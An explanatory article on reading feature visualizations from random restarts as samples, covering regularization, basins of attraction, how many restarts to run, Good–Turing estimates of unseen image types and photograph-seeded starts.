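# Reading feature visualizations from random restarts as samples: how to run, group, test and report them

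## What a feature visualization is and why one image may mislead

A feature visualization is an input, usually an image, that an optimizer has adjusted until one part of a neural network responds strongly to it. Researchers use these images to work out what that part detects. The technique dates from 2009. Each run produces one image, which is a problem when the part responds to several quite different things.

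The standard example comes from GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier that later papers call InceptionV1. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. One detector's responses across all positions make up a channel. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimized a single image for channel 55 of layer mixed4e. They then optimized several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them, and got images of cats, foxes and cars.

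In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to the same channel and described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that some subtle property unites these, since the visualizations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork as distinct things. The earlier description differs slightly, because it included foxes but not cat legs. Both descriptions come from people looking at pictures and naming what they see, so some variation is unsurprising, but it is a reason for caution about any exact count of the things a channel responds to.

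A single image can mislead even when the channel has one theme. For channel 143 in the earlier layer mixed4a, plain optimization produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert changed their reading to fur texture. Photographs that activated the channel broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

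### What the optimizer maximizes

A *unit* is the part of the network whose value we maximize. It can be a neuron (one detector at one position), a whole channel, or an output such as the score for "bell pepper". It can also be a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.

An image that maximizes a whole channel reveals little about whether any one neuron in it depends on position, because the channel objective ignores position by construction, as Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. When the objective is a class probability, the optimizer can raise it by making the other classes unlikely, without adding much of the class itself to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images by maximizing the raw class scores that the network computes before it converts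 them to probabilities.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later shift from single neurons to features, which it defines broadly as any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. Researchers now often study one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set.

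Whatever the unit, the objective has the same form. Write a(x) for the unit's response to an image x, and R(x) for a penalty that grows as x looks less like an acceptable image. The optimizer searches for the x that makes

a(x) − R(x)

as large as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who introduced the method, had no penalty term and instead held the overall magnitude of the input fixed. Some limit of this kind is necessary, since for a unit that is linear in its input, turning up the contrast would raise the response forever. A recent example of an explicit penalty is the one in *SALVE* (2025), which adds a cost for large pixel values to a cost for differences between neighbouring pixels, each with its own weight.

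The search is a loop, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set out as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and read off the unit's response.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much a small change would raise or lower the response and the penalty.
4. Update the image: new x = x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small step sizes that the researcher picks by trial.
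5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of steps or once the response passes a threshold.

This is the procedure that trains networks, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The number of steps varies widely. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560, using Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable. The loop isn't guaranteed to find the image with the strongest response, because the response has many local maxima and the one the loop climbs toward depends on the random noise it starts from.

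### Why the plain loop gives noise

Without a penalty or other restriction, the loop usually ends in high-frequency noise, where brightness jumps sharply from one pixel to the next. In one example in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the network labels the final image "bell pepper", but a person sees only static.

Part of the cause is how networks shrink images. A convolution with stride 2 moves its window two pixels at a time, so different pixels are multiplied by different weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 window whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The gradient of the summed outputs is +1 for three pixels in each block of four and −1 for the fourth, which forms a regular grid unrelated to the image. A 1 × 1 window with stride 2 reads only one pixel in four, so the other three get no gradient. *Model Stitching and Visualization How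 GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, contains such layers.

Pooling, which merges neighbouring values, has a similar effect. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the frequencies in ResNet50's gradients and found a jump at each max-pooling step, where the network keeps only the largest value in a neighbourhood. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with averaging changed the pattern markedly. They were studying maps of which pixels matter to a decision, but feature visualization uses the same gradient. So at least some of the noise comes from the network's architecture rather than from what it learned.

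The noise probably has causes other than the network's architecture. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) connects it to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that flip a network's answer, and reports that networks more resistant to such changes show less noise.

### What the remedies do

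*Frequency penalties* reduce the noise directly. Total variation, the usual one, penalizes the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Slightly blurring the image at every step has much the same effect. The penalty also suppresses real edges, because they too are sharp differences between neighbours.

*Random jitter* shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, usually with a small rotation and rescaling. A pattern that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the stride grid no longer does so after a shift, but a dog's ear can still excite it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, scaled it by up to 5% and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

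*Learned image priors* restrict the search to images that a second model can generate. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses a generator network G to turn a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture, and the loop adjusts h to maximize a(G(h)) − R(h). The pictures look far more like photographs, but it is hard to tell which model a given detail came from. Bladon and Bent (2026) avoided such priors when they visualized a model that predicts brain activity in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, because a face in the output might reflect the generator's ability to produce faces and not the selectivity of the brain region.

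*Fourier parameterization* changes the variables the optimizer adjusts but keeps the same objective. Any image is a sum of waves, with broad waves carrying the layout and fine waves carrying the detail. The optimizer adjusts the wave coefficients z, and the image is x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w multiplies each coefficient by a fixed amount, larger for broad waves. An equal step in z therefore changes the layout more than the detail. The objective still has the same peaks, but the optimizer may reach a different one. In 2017 it was unclear whether this only sped up the search or also acted as a regularizer, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had evidence for both views.

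It also stopped being enough for newer kinds of image network. Fel and colleagues applied it to one of these, a vision transformer, and averaged the frequencies of ten visualizations for each of 1,000 classes. The images held much more high-frequency energy than real photographs do. To correct this, they held the strength of every wave at its average over natural images and let the optimizer change only the phases, which set where the waves' peaks fall. Two years later, in *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) still found repetitive patterns in the output of both methods on modern networks. Instead of maximizing an activation, they matched the distribution of internal activations to that of real reference images. The resulting pictures are easier to read, but what can appear in them now depends partly on the choice of reference photographs.

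*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied the older tricks of jitter, total variation and frequency filtering to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Raw channels and sparse-autoencoder features needed different settings, but both needed a starting image that Stable Diffusion had generated with the target feature artificially amplified. Without it, the visualizations of both collapsed into noise.

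I would therefore read any feature visualization as a joint product of the unit and the settings.

The same unit may yield a different picture if the penalty changes. The optimization loop also returns only high-scoring images. For that reason, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it mode-seeking and argue for describing how a feature reshapes the whole distribution of natural images.

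### Terms for comparing several runs

The obvious response to the one-image problem is to run the loop again. A *restart* is one run from fresh random noise, and its *endpoint* is the image it stops at. Bladon and Bent, for instance, ran five restarts for each brain region.

A *mode* is a region of strongly activating inputs, separated from other such regions by inputs that activate the unit less. Suppose a unit's input is a single number between 0 and 10. Its response peaks at 10 when the input is 2, falls to 3 at 4, and peaks again at 9 when the input is 7. A restart from 1 ends at 2, a restart from 6 ends at 7, and the unit has two modes. If we consider only inputs below 5, it has one. The number of modes for images also depends on which images we consider, so anyone making a claim about modes has to state which images it covers.

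A *facet* is one of several appearances of a single concept. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) visualized the "movie theater" output of a classifier. They obtained pictures of the inside, with its rows of seats, and of the facade from the street, which looks almost nothing like the inside.

An *invariance* is a change to the input that leaves the response nearly the same. For example, complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a particular angle and width wherever they fall within a small area. Cadena and colleagues note that in a realistic model of such a cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the stripes. One position still produces a slightly stronger response than the rest, so maximization returns a single striped patch. It returns the same kind of patch for a simple cell, even though a simple cell's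 response does depend on the position.

A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated features, as channel 55 does with cats and cars. A possible explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. With two neurons, for example, one feature could lie along the first neuron, another along the second, and a third halfway between. Each neuron would then respond to two features. In GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a fairly pure car detector in one layer, and the next layer spread its signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

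The same mixed set of endpoints can therefore come from unrelated features, from facets of one concept, or from a broad invariance if the runs stop at different places along it. The endpoints may not be peaks, since Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert saw their images keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. Some variety is just noise. For one raw channel in Stable Diffusion, Szokalski and Modrzejewski got butterfly shapes at one stage of the image-generation process and, at two later stages, noise that differed from seed to seed.

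Erhan and colleagues anticipated in 2009 that restarts might produce different images, and suggested averaging the results, keeping the strongest or showing them all. They had little need to do so, because their nine random starts mostly gave one pattern per unit. Their advice also leaves open what different images would mean. If ten restarts give three kinds of image, the unit may have three meanings, the optimizer may have settled at three local optima, or neither may be true.

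## What random restarts sample and how many to run

Suppose ten restarts produce three kinds of image, split seven, two and one. That split estimates how often this optimizer, started from this kind of noise, stops at each kind. It does not estimate how strongly each kind activates the unit, or how often each kind appears among real photographs that activate it. These three distributions can differ greatly.

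### Three distributions over the same inputs

The *restart distribution* is the distribution of endpoints that a given choice of starting noise, optimizer and regularizer produces. A peak's *basin* is the set of starting images from which the optimizer reaches that peak. The chance that a restart ends at a peak is therefore the chance that a random starting image falls in that peak's basin.

Research on general optimization has used this description for decades. In *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1985) treated restarts as draws from a multinomial distribution, like repeated rolls of a loaded die. Each local optimum is a face of the die, and the probability of rolling it is its basin's share of the search space, regardless of the peak's height. They drew their starting points uniformly, but noted that any other distribution would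 work if the basins were measured by that distribution instead.

Height does matter for the *activation-weighted density*. This gives each input x a probability density proportional to

exp[(a(x) − R(x)) / T],

where a(x) − R(x) is the ordinary loop's objective and T is a temperature. A low temperature concentrates the density on the highest peak, and a high one spreads it out. Nguyen and colleagues derive a density of this type by multiplying p(x), the probability of the image under some model of natural images, by p(y|x), the probability that the network assigns to the unit or class y. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and its gradient has the same two terms as the ordinary loop. But drawing from the density takes a sampler, which also adds random noise at every step. The ordinary loop has no such noise. It climbs to a nearby peak and stays there, so repeating it does not sample from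 this density, however many times one does it.

The remaining distribution is *natural inputs above a threshold*, which a researcher samples by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those with a response above some value. The mix depends on what is common in the collection. *Feature Visualization* points out that photographs have the advantage of showing moderate responses as well as extreme ones. But they also contain things that merely occur together. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone doesn't show whether the unit detects the bird or the branch. They add that the common practice of looking at the nine photographs with the strongest responses may reveal only one of several kinds of feature that a unit prefers.

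### A calculation with two peaks

The following is a calculation with an invented unit, not an experiment on a network. The input has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The response is the larger of 4x₁ and 3x₂, and the penalty is half the squared length of the input. The optimizer therefore maximizes

max(4x₁, 3x₂) − (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

Where 4x₁ is larger than 3x₂, the gradient is (4 − x₁, −x₂), which points straight at a peak at (4, 0), where the objective is 16 − 8 = 8. Where 3x₂ is larger, the gradient points straight at a lower peak at (0, 3), where the objective is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. The border between their basins is the line 4x₁ = 3x₂, which runs through the origin. If the starts come from a standard normal distribution, which is symmetric about the origin, half of them fall on each side of the line, so half the restarts reach each peak.

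To find how the activation-weighted density splits between the two peaks, we can complete the square in the exponent of exp(objective/T). On the tall peak's side, this gives a bell curve centred on (4, 0) with variance T, multiplied by exp(8/T). On the short peak's side, it gives a bell curve of the same width centred on (0, 3), multiplied by exp(4.5/T). At T = 1, the tall peak's multiplier is e^3.5, or about 33, times the short peak's. The border cuts off 0.07% of the tall peak's bell curve and 3.6% of the short peak's, so the split is about 97:3. At T = 2, the tall peak's multiplier is only 5.8 times the short peak's, and the split is about 86:14.

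Natural inputs can reverse the order. Suppose 10% of them lie at the tall peak, where the response is 16, and 90% at the short peak, where it is 9, because the short peak's subject is more common. Any response threshold below 9 then gives a 10:90 split of natural examples, while a threshold of 10 leaves only examples from the tall peak.

| What we sample | Tall peak | Short peak |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts from standard normal noise | 50% | 50% |
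| Activation-weighted density, T = 1 | 97% | 3% |
| Activation-weighted density, T = 2 | 86% | 14% |
| Natural inputs, threshold below 9 | 10% | 90% |

At T = 1, the penalty's part of the density, exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), has exactly the shape of the starting noise, so the first two rows show two uses of the same noise. Starting an optimizer from it gives a 50:50 split, while weighting it by the exponential of the response gives 97:3. Making the tall peak taller doesn't change the restart split. If we replace 4x₁ by 40x₁, the objective at that peak rises from 8 to 800, but the border still passes through the origin and restarts still split 50:50.

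In many real landscapes, higher peaks tend to have larger basins. *Landscape statistics of the low autocorrelated binary string problem* examined several families of problems that minimize an energy over binary strings, so a deep minimum there corresponds to a high peak here. In almost all of them, the logarithm of a minimum's basin size grew roughly in line with its depth. The exception was the random energy model, where neighbouring strings have unrelated energies and all the low minima had basins of about the same size. *Perspective* (2017), a review of energy landscapes in machine learning, suggests that for a range of models the best solution has the largest basin.

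Those results concern short strings and the training of small models, so they give some reason to expect a link for images but don't guarantee one. With little extra work, a researcher can record the objective's value at each endpoint and check whether the most frequent kind of image also scores highest on the objective.

### The optimizer helps to decide the basins

The Fourier parameterization is a preconditioner. Using it in effect stretches some directions of the input space and then runs gradient ascent as usual. The optima stay where they are because the transformed gradient is zero wherever the original gradient is zero, but everywhere else the direction of the step can change. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explained that this can stretch and shrink the basins of attraction, and so change which optimum the search reaches.

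The two-peak unit shows how this happens (again, by calculation). The preconditioner leaves both peaks' positions and heights unchanged. Suppose it makes x₂ move much faster than x₁. A restart from (−1, −2) begins on the tall peak's side, because 4x₁ = −4 is larger than 3x₂ = −6, and plain ascent takes it to (4, 0). With the preconditioner, x₂ climbs towards 0 while x₁ hardly moves. Once x₂ passes −4/3, 3x₂ becomes the larger term, and the restart goes to (0, 3). In the limit of a very large difference in speed, 40% of restarts reach the tall peak and 60% reach the short one. If x₁ is the fast coordinate instead, 65% reach the tall peak and 35% reach the short one.

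Switching from pixels to a Fourier parameterization can change the starting images as well as the basins. If the code draws random wave coefficients and then scales them, the starting images have more broad light and dark patches than images of random pixels. Any difference between the two set-ups' results could then come from either change.

The choice of optimizer can change where a start ends up, even without a preconditioner. Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms*, simulated three interacting atoms with four stable arrangements. They ran several optimizers from the same 170,607 starting arrangements. Depending on the optimizer and its settings, 4% to 23% of the starts ended in a different arrangement from the one reached by steepest descent in very small steps. For one optimizer, FIRE, raising the maximum step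 size from 0.1 to 0.5 increased this share from 3.7% to 11.2%.

The effect is much larger in more dimensions. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, studied soft disks packed into a square, using a very accurate equation solver as their reference for steepest descent. As the number of disks grew, the popular optimizers FIRE and L-BFGS matched the reference less often. Beyond about 64 disks, or 126 coordinates, they almost never reached the same minimum as the reference from a random start. They also reached slightly lower energies on average.

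I expect the basins in feature visualization to depend on the optimizer in the same way, even though disks aren't neural networks, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates and Adam, like FIRE, uses momentum. Adam is still a reasonable choice, but the share of restarts that reach each basin applies to Adam with a particular learning rate, and anyone who changes the learning rate should count again.

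Repeated optimizations from the same starting image can end in different images. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six optimizations per class that all began from the same noise image with the same settings. The final images were similar but not identical, even though the random seeds were fixed. The thesis presents this variability as a useful way to explore what a neuron has learned. A starting image may therefore have some chance of reaching each of several peaks, and a peak's share is that chance averaged over the starting noise. Six runs from one noise image can't replace six restarts from different noise images, because they show only what the optimizer can reach from that one image.

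For images, the practical way to estimate each basin's share is to run restarts and count where they end. Physicists can measure basins directly in small systems. The method in *Perspective* sends random walkers through a basin and compares its volume with that of a region of known size, but each step requires a complete optimization to check that the walker is still inside. We also can't judge a basin's size by looking near its optimum. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (2016) explains that in high dimensions most of a basin's volume lies far from the optimum, at distances where nearly all points belong to other basins.

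### What it means when every restart agrees

Suppose that n independent restarts all end in the same group. If the other groups together held a share q of the restart distribution, the chance of missing them every time would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share that the other groups may still hold, at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table gives the calculated values.

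| Restarts, all in agreement | Share that other groups may still hold |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

From about 20 restarts on, 3/n is a good approximation. These are upper limits, and the true share may well be zero. But the limits are very weak for small n. With five restarts, the number Bladon and Bent used, other images could still make up nearly half of the restart distribution even if all five agreed.

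*An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (de Amorim, 2026) leads to the same conclusion through a lower bound on how often runs agree. k-means++ sorts data into clusters, and its result depends on a random start. If m different results are possible, r runs all agree with probability at least (1/m)^(r−1), however likely each result is. With two possible results, four runs agree at least one time in eight, and five runs at least one time in sixteen. Someone who runs four restarts on each of 100 units, where every unit has two equally likely images, should expect about 12 units to look as though they had only one image.

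For four or five restarts, the 95% figure is slightly too high. The formula is for a group named in advance, but we identify the winning group from the same restarts. By my calculation, the worst-case confidence is 90% for four restarts and 93% for five. With nine or more, the difference is negligible.

We can also use the formula to choose how many restarts to run. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a group with a 5% share, we need ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 restarts, which rounds up to 59. De Amorim describes an equivalent rule by Corominas for deciding when to stop a search, which gives 299 runs for a share of 1%. At 2,560 steps per image, as in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 59 restarts take about 151,000 steps for one unit. That is reasonable for a unit that an argument depends on, but doing it for every channel in a network would take a lot of compute.

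All of this assumes independent restarts with the same settings. Images optimized together with a diversity term don't qualify, because each image affects the others. A set with the ugly results removed doesn't qualify either, unless the stated procedure includes the removal rule and the count includes the removed images.

### Estimating the share nobody has seen

When the restarts disagree, we want to know how much of the restart distribution lies in groups that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate answers this with a very simple formula:

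unseen share ≈ (number of groups seen exactly once) / n.

In the split of seven, two and one, one group appears only once in ten restarts, so the next restart has an estimated 10% chance of producing a new kind of image.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula as a form of leave-one-out testing. The test sets aside each restart in turn and checks whether its group appears among the others. The group is missing from the others exactly when it appears only once in the full sample. The fraction of restarts whose group appears once therefore estimates how often a new restart will belong to a group not seen before.

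*On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) relates I. J. Good's account that Alan Turing developed the estimate during his wartime work on the German navy's Enigma machine. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to pick ones that others had used before. The estimate has almost no bias and requires no assumptions about the number or sizes of the groups.

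This estimate is noisy for small n. In the example, if the one odd restart had joined the largest group, the estimate would have been zero. If one of the two restarts in the middle group had produced something new instead, it would have been 30%. When all restarts agree, the estimate is zero even for n = 4, although other groups could account for as much as 53% of restarts. For unanimous results, the upper limit in the table is therefore more useful than the estimate.

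The shares of the groups that do appear are uncertain too. If seven of ten restarts fall in one group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's true share runs from 35% to 93%. I wouldn't read much into the difference between a unit that splits 7:3 and one that splits 5:5.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan took a Bayesian approach to the same problem. They assumed in advance that every number of optima was equally likely, and that for any given number every division of the space into basins was equally likely. After n restarts with w different results, the expected unseen share is then

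w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1)),

and the expected number of optima is w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2). Ten restarts with three different results give an unseen share of 13% and an expected total of 5.4 optima. These formulas use only n and w, so a split of 4:3:3 gives the same answers as 7:2:1. Good–Turing gives 0% for the one and 10% for the other.

One of their stopping rules is to continue until the expected number of optima rounds to the number already found. This works out to 8 restarts if only one group has appeared, 17 for two groups, 30 for three and 47 for four. The number grows quickly because each new group is evidence of more to come. In their tests on standard problems with 2 to 10 optima, the number of restarts had to roughly double to find each new optimum.

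I would treat these numbers as minimums. Suryadevara and colleagues found that the widths of basins along random lines are log-normally distributed, and earlier work had found the same for volumes. Such a landscape has a few large basins and many small ones. If image objectives are similar, a prior that makes all divisions equally likely will probably underestimate the number of peaks. Boender and Rinnooy Kan warned that finding every optimum can take an extremely long time when many basins are small, and suggested stopping in that case once the groups already seen hold a chosen share of the total.

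### Stopping rules built for a different goal

Most stopping rules are designed to find only the best optimum. De Amorim's rule stops when another run is unlikely to beat the best result so far. It uses the smallest of three limits on that probability. One is the Good–Turing estimate, and another is 1/r after r runs, because each of r independent runs is equally likely to beat all the others. On 34 data sets with a tolerance of 5%, the rule stopped after 6 to 40 runs, with a median of 32.

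Those numbers don't apply to feature visualization, where the weaker images matter too. If a channel responds to both cats and cars, the car image is part of the finding even if every cat image scores higher. A rule that ends the restarts once the best score stops improving could end them before a car image appears.

Rules that aim to find every optimum are a closer match. *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (Lagaris and Tsoulos, 2007) proposed three. One measures how much of the search region the restarts have covered, another compares expected quantities with measured ones, and the third estimates the number of optima. De Amorim also tested a rule by Ohsaki and Yamakawa that weighs the hypothesis that all optima have appeared against the hypothesis that one is missing. On 19 of the 34 data sets, this rule did not stop within 1,000 runs in any of 200 repetitions,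 because a result that has appeared only once keeps the rule's score above its threshold, and such results kept appearing on real data.

This warning applies to images. Finding every group may be impossible, but one can support the claim that other groups hold at most 5% of the restart distribution. For a first look at a unit, I would run about ten restarts. If all of them agreed, other groups could still hold up to 26% of the distribution. To claim that restarts give only one kind of image, I would run 59.

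Every count here also depends on how similar two images must be to go in the same group, so we have to choose that criterion before counting. Two runs of k-means++ can return exactly the same value, but two optimized images almost never match pixel for pixel. A very strict criterion puts every endpoint in its own group and makes the Good–Turing estimate 100%, while a very loose one puts them all in one group and makes the estimate zero.

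### The 2009 evidence that restarts agree

The expectation that restarts will agree dates from the report that introduced the method. Erhan and colleagues studied two kinds of network current in 2009: a deep belief network, which can also generate inputs, and a stack of denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted inputs. They trained these on 2.5 million distorted images of handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and 100,000 patches of natural images (12 × 12 pixels).

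For each unit, they ran the optimization from nine random starts. They drew each starting pixel independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then followed the gradient, rescaling the input after each step to the average magnitude of the training examples, until the response stopped rising by much. They kept the result with the strongest response as the unit's picture. For four third-layer units of the autoencoder stack, they also showed how the results varied between starts.

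Most starts gave roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum responses. This surprised the researchers, because the response of a third-layer unit is a complicated function with no obvious reason to have a single peak. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units' responses were closer to having one peak than expected.

The report doesn't give the number of starts that agreed for each unit, or a measure of similarity. Even if all nine agreed for some unit, other patterns could make up as much as 28% of its restart distribution, because nine restarts would miss a 28% share about 5% of the time. If eight of nine agreed, the limit is 43% by the same kind of calculation. The evidence is stronger for units in general than for any single unit. If most units had a second pattern with a 28% share, such patterns should have shown up repeatedly.

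Another experiment in the same report generated inputs from the deep belief network with one unit held on, which samples what goes with that unit instead of maximizing its response. For patches of natural images, the samples for a unit mostly showed one pattern. For digits, each unit seemed to have one or two modes, and the average sample sometimes looked like two digits on top of each other. This doesn't directly contradict the agreement between restarts, because the samples were for second-layer units of the deep belief network and the restarts shown were for third-layer units of the other model. It does suggest that agreement between restarts and a single mode under sampling are separate findings.

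When Erhan and colleagues moved from 12 × 12 pixel patches to 20 × 20 ones, the optimization no longer converged to a single optimum, and the generated samples had many modes. They suspected that the smaller patches and the digits were easy cases. Later summaries tend to omit the result for larger patches.

A decade later, however, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that in larger networks, optimization from different random images often converges to similar results, and they gave this as a reason to develop ways to force diversity. They also described a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. Restarts may therefore converge to similar images even if the unit responds to several things, just as restarts for a complex cell can all converge to one striped patch although the cell also responds to shifted versions of it.

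### Basins that the starting noise hardly touches

Running more restarts only improves the estimate of the restart distribution. If the starting noise almost never lands in a peak's basin, that peak has almost no share of the distribution, and no realistic number of restarts will reach it.

If the starting noise for the two-peak unit is centred at (1, 0) instead of the origin, with its standard deviation still 1, then by calculation 79% of restarts reach the tall peak and 21% the short one. Someone who prefers to start from a nearly uniform image might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1. The border between the basins would then be eight standard deviations from the centre, and the short peak's share would fall to less than one in a trillion. Ten thousand restarts would all reach the tall peak. The formula would correctly limit other groups to 0.03% of the restart distribution, even though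 the short peak would still be there, with its response of 9.

Starting images made of independent pixel noise differ very little in their broad layout. Suppose each pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as Erhan and colleagues did for their much smaller inputs. The average brightness of the image is then 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.0013, and the average brightness of the left and right halves typically differs by about 0.002. In a photograph of a dark building against a bright sky, the difference can easily be a hundred times as large. The starts therefore differ in fine detail but look nearly identical at the scale of whole objects. If the optimizer can reach one of a unit's peaks only from an image with a particular broad layout, it will practically never find that peak from this noise. Reaching it requires a different kind of start or a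 change to the objective.

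## Finding responses that plain restarts miss

To reach peaks that the starting noise almost never leads to, researchers have mostly tried two remedies. They start the optimizer from photographs instead of noise, or they optimize several images at once and reward them for differing from one another. (Samplers that add noise at every step can also escape a peak, but they need checks of their own.)

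### Starting from averaged photographs

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues worked with a close variant of AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012. Its training set was ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their procedure for one unit was:

1. Collect photographs that go with the unit. For an output unit such as "grocery store", take all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in that class. For a hidden unit, take the 1,000 photographs or patches, out of 50,000, that activate it most.
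2. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer. For a hidden unit, record the activations in the unit's own layer instead.
3. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Then compress it to two numbers with t-SNE, which puts similar photographs close together on a flat map.
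4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
5. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run the ordinary optimization from each of the ten averages.

Only the starting image differs from a plain restart. Averaging 15 photographs shrinks details that vary independently to about a quarter of their size (1/√15) but leaves anything the photographs share, such as a blue sky at the top, unchanged. The starting images therefore differ in broad layout, while those made of pixel noise all have nearly the same layout. Averages of 15 worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200.

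For the "grocery store" unit, the method produced rows of fruit and vegetables in various colours, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For "movie theater", the exterior views included both day and night scenes. The "bow tie" images included one person, two people and cats.

Some of the grocery images activated other output units more strongly than the grocery store unit. The network's top label was "custard apple" for one and "fig" for another, with "grocery store" second for both, which makes some sense because many training photographs of grocery stores are mostly fruit. Anyone using this method should therefore record how strongly each final image activates the target unit, and compare that with the plain restarts.

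In the first two layers, different starts gave images with no noticeable differences. From the third layer on, the images differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they showed different numbers or kinds of objects. Nguyen and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such units are. One unit in the sixth layer produced what looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most strongly also included whales and sharks, so it may detect something like "underwater", or the clusters may have mixed several things. Two other visualization methods did not show which explanation was right.

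### Different starts can end in the same image

Different starting images can lead to the same result. For one hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues started from images of a white photocopier and a truck, and both runs ended in a yellow dog. For the "bell pepper" output, they started from images of stuffed and cut-open peppers, and the runs ended in something like a whole pepper.

They suggested several explanations for the peppers, and a run that ends in a whole pepper is consistent with all of them. Stuffed and whole peppers may have so much in common that the start was too weak a hint. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers, in which case there is no stuffed-pepper peak to find. Or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that their basin is very large, though a small stuffed-pepper basin could still exist.

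They also started from blends of two photographs, moving from one to the other in steps. The results usually showed one type of image or the other, and rarely a mixture.

*NeuroVolve* (2025), a more recent example from brain research, optimized the same 1,000 photographs for each person and each visual brain region to raise the region's predicted response. In every region, the 50 strongest optimized images resembled one another more than the 50 strongest original photographs did. Both sets contained only the top 50, so selection alone doesn't explain the difference, and the optimization had pulled varied starts towards common features.

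Another limitation is that the number of clusters is set by hand. Nguyen and colleagues chose ten, so the method returns ten images whether the unit has two facets or fifty. They left open how to find the true number.

### Other ways to use the photographs

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, had already clustered the photographs of a class by their activations in the last hidden layer. They called these clusters styles, which could differ in the scale, angle or colour of the object. Each hidden neuron in this type of network outputs either zero or a positive number, so a style has a characteristic pattern of neurons that are on and off. The researchers changed the network rather than the starting image. During the optimization, they applied a style's pattern as a mask, so that only the neurons belonging to that style could influence the image.

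They also tried random masks that switched off about half the neurons in the last two hidden layers, with two random starting images for each mask. Changing the mask affected the style of the object more than changing the starting image did. This is early evidence that a class unit can have several styles that random restarts alone mostly miss. But the optimizer is maximizing the score of a partly disabled network, so one should run the resulting image through the whole network before calling it one of the unit's preferred images.

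Newer methods often group the data without optimization. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image regions that activate a unit most. A region is a position in a convolutional network or a patch in a vision transformer. Several regions can come from one photograph, so a picture of a turtle and a diver can supply an example of each. Collecting more regions brings in weaker responses and may reveal more concepts.

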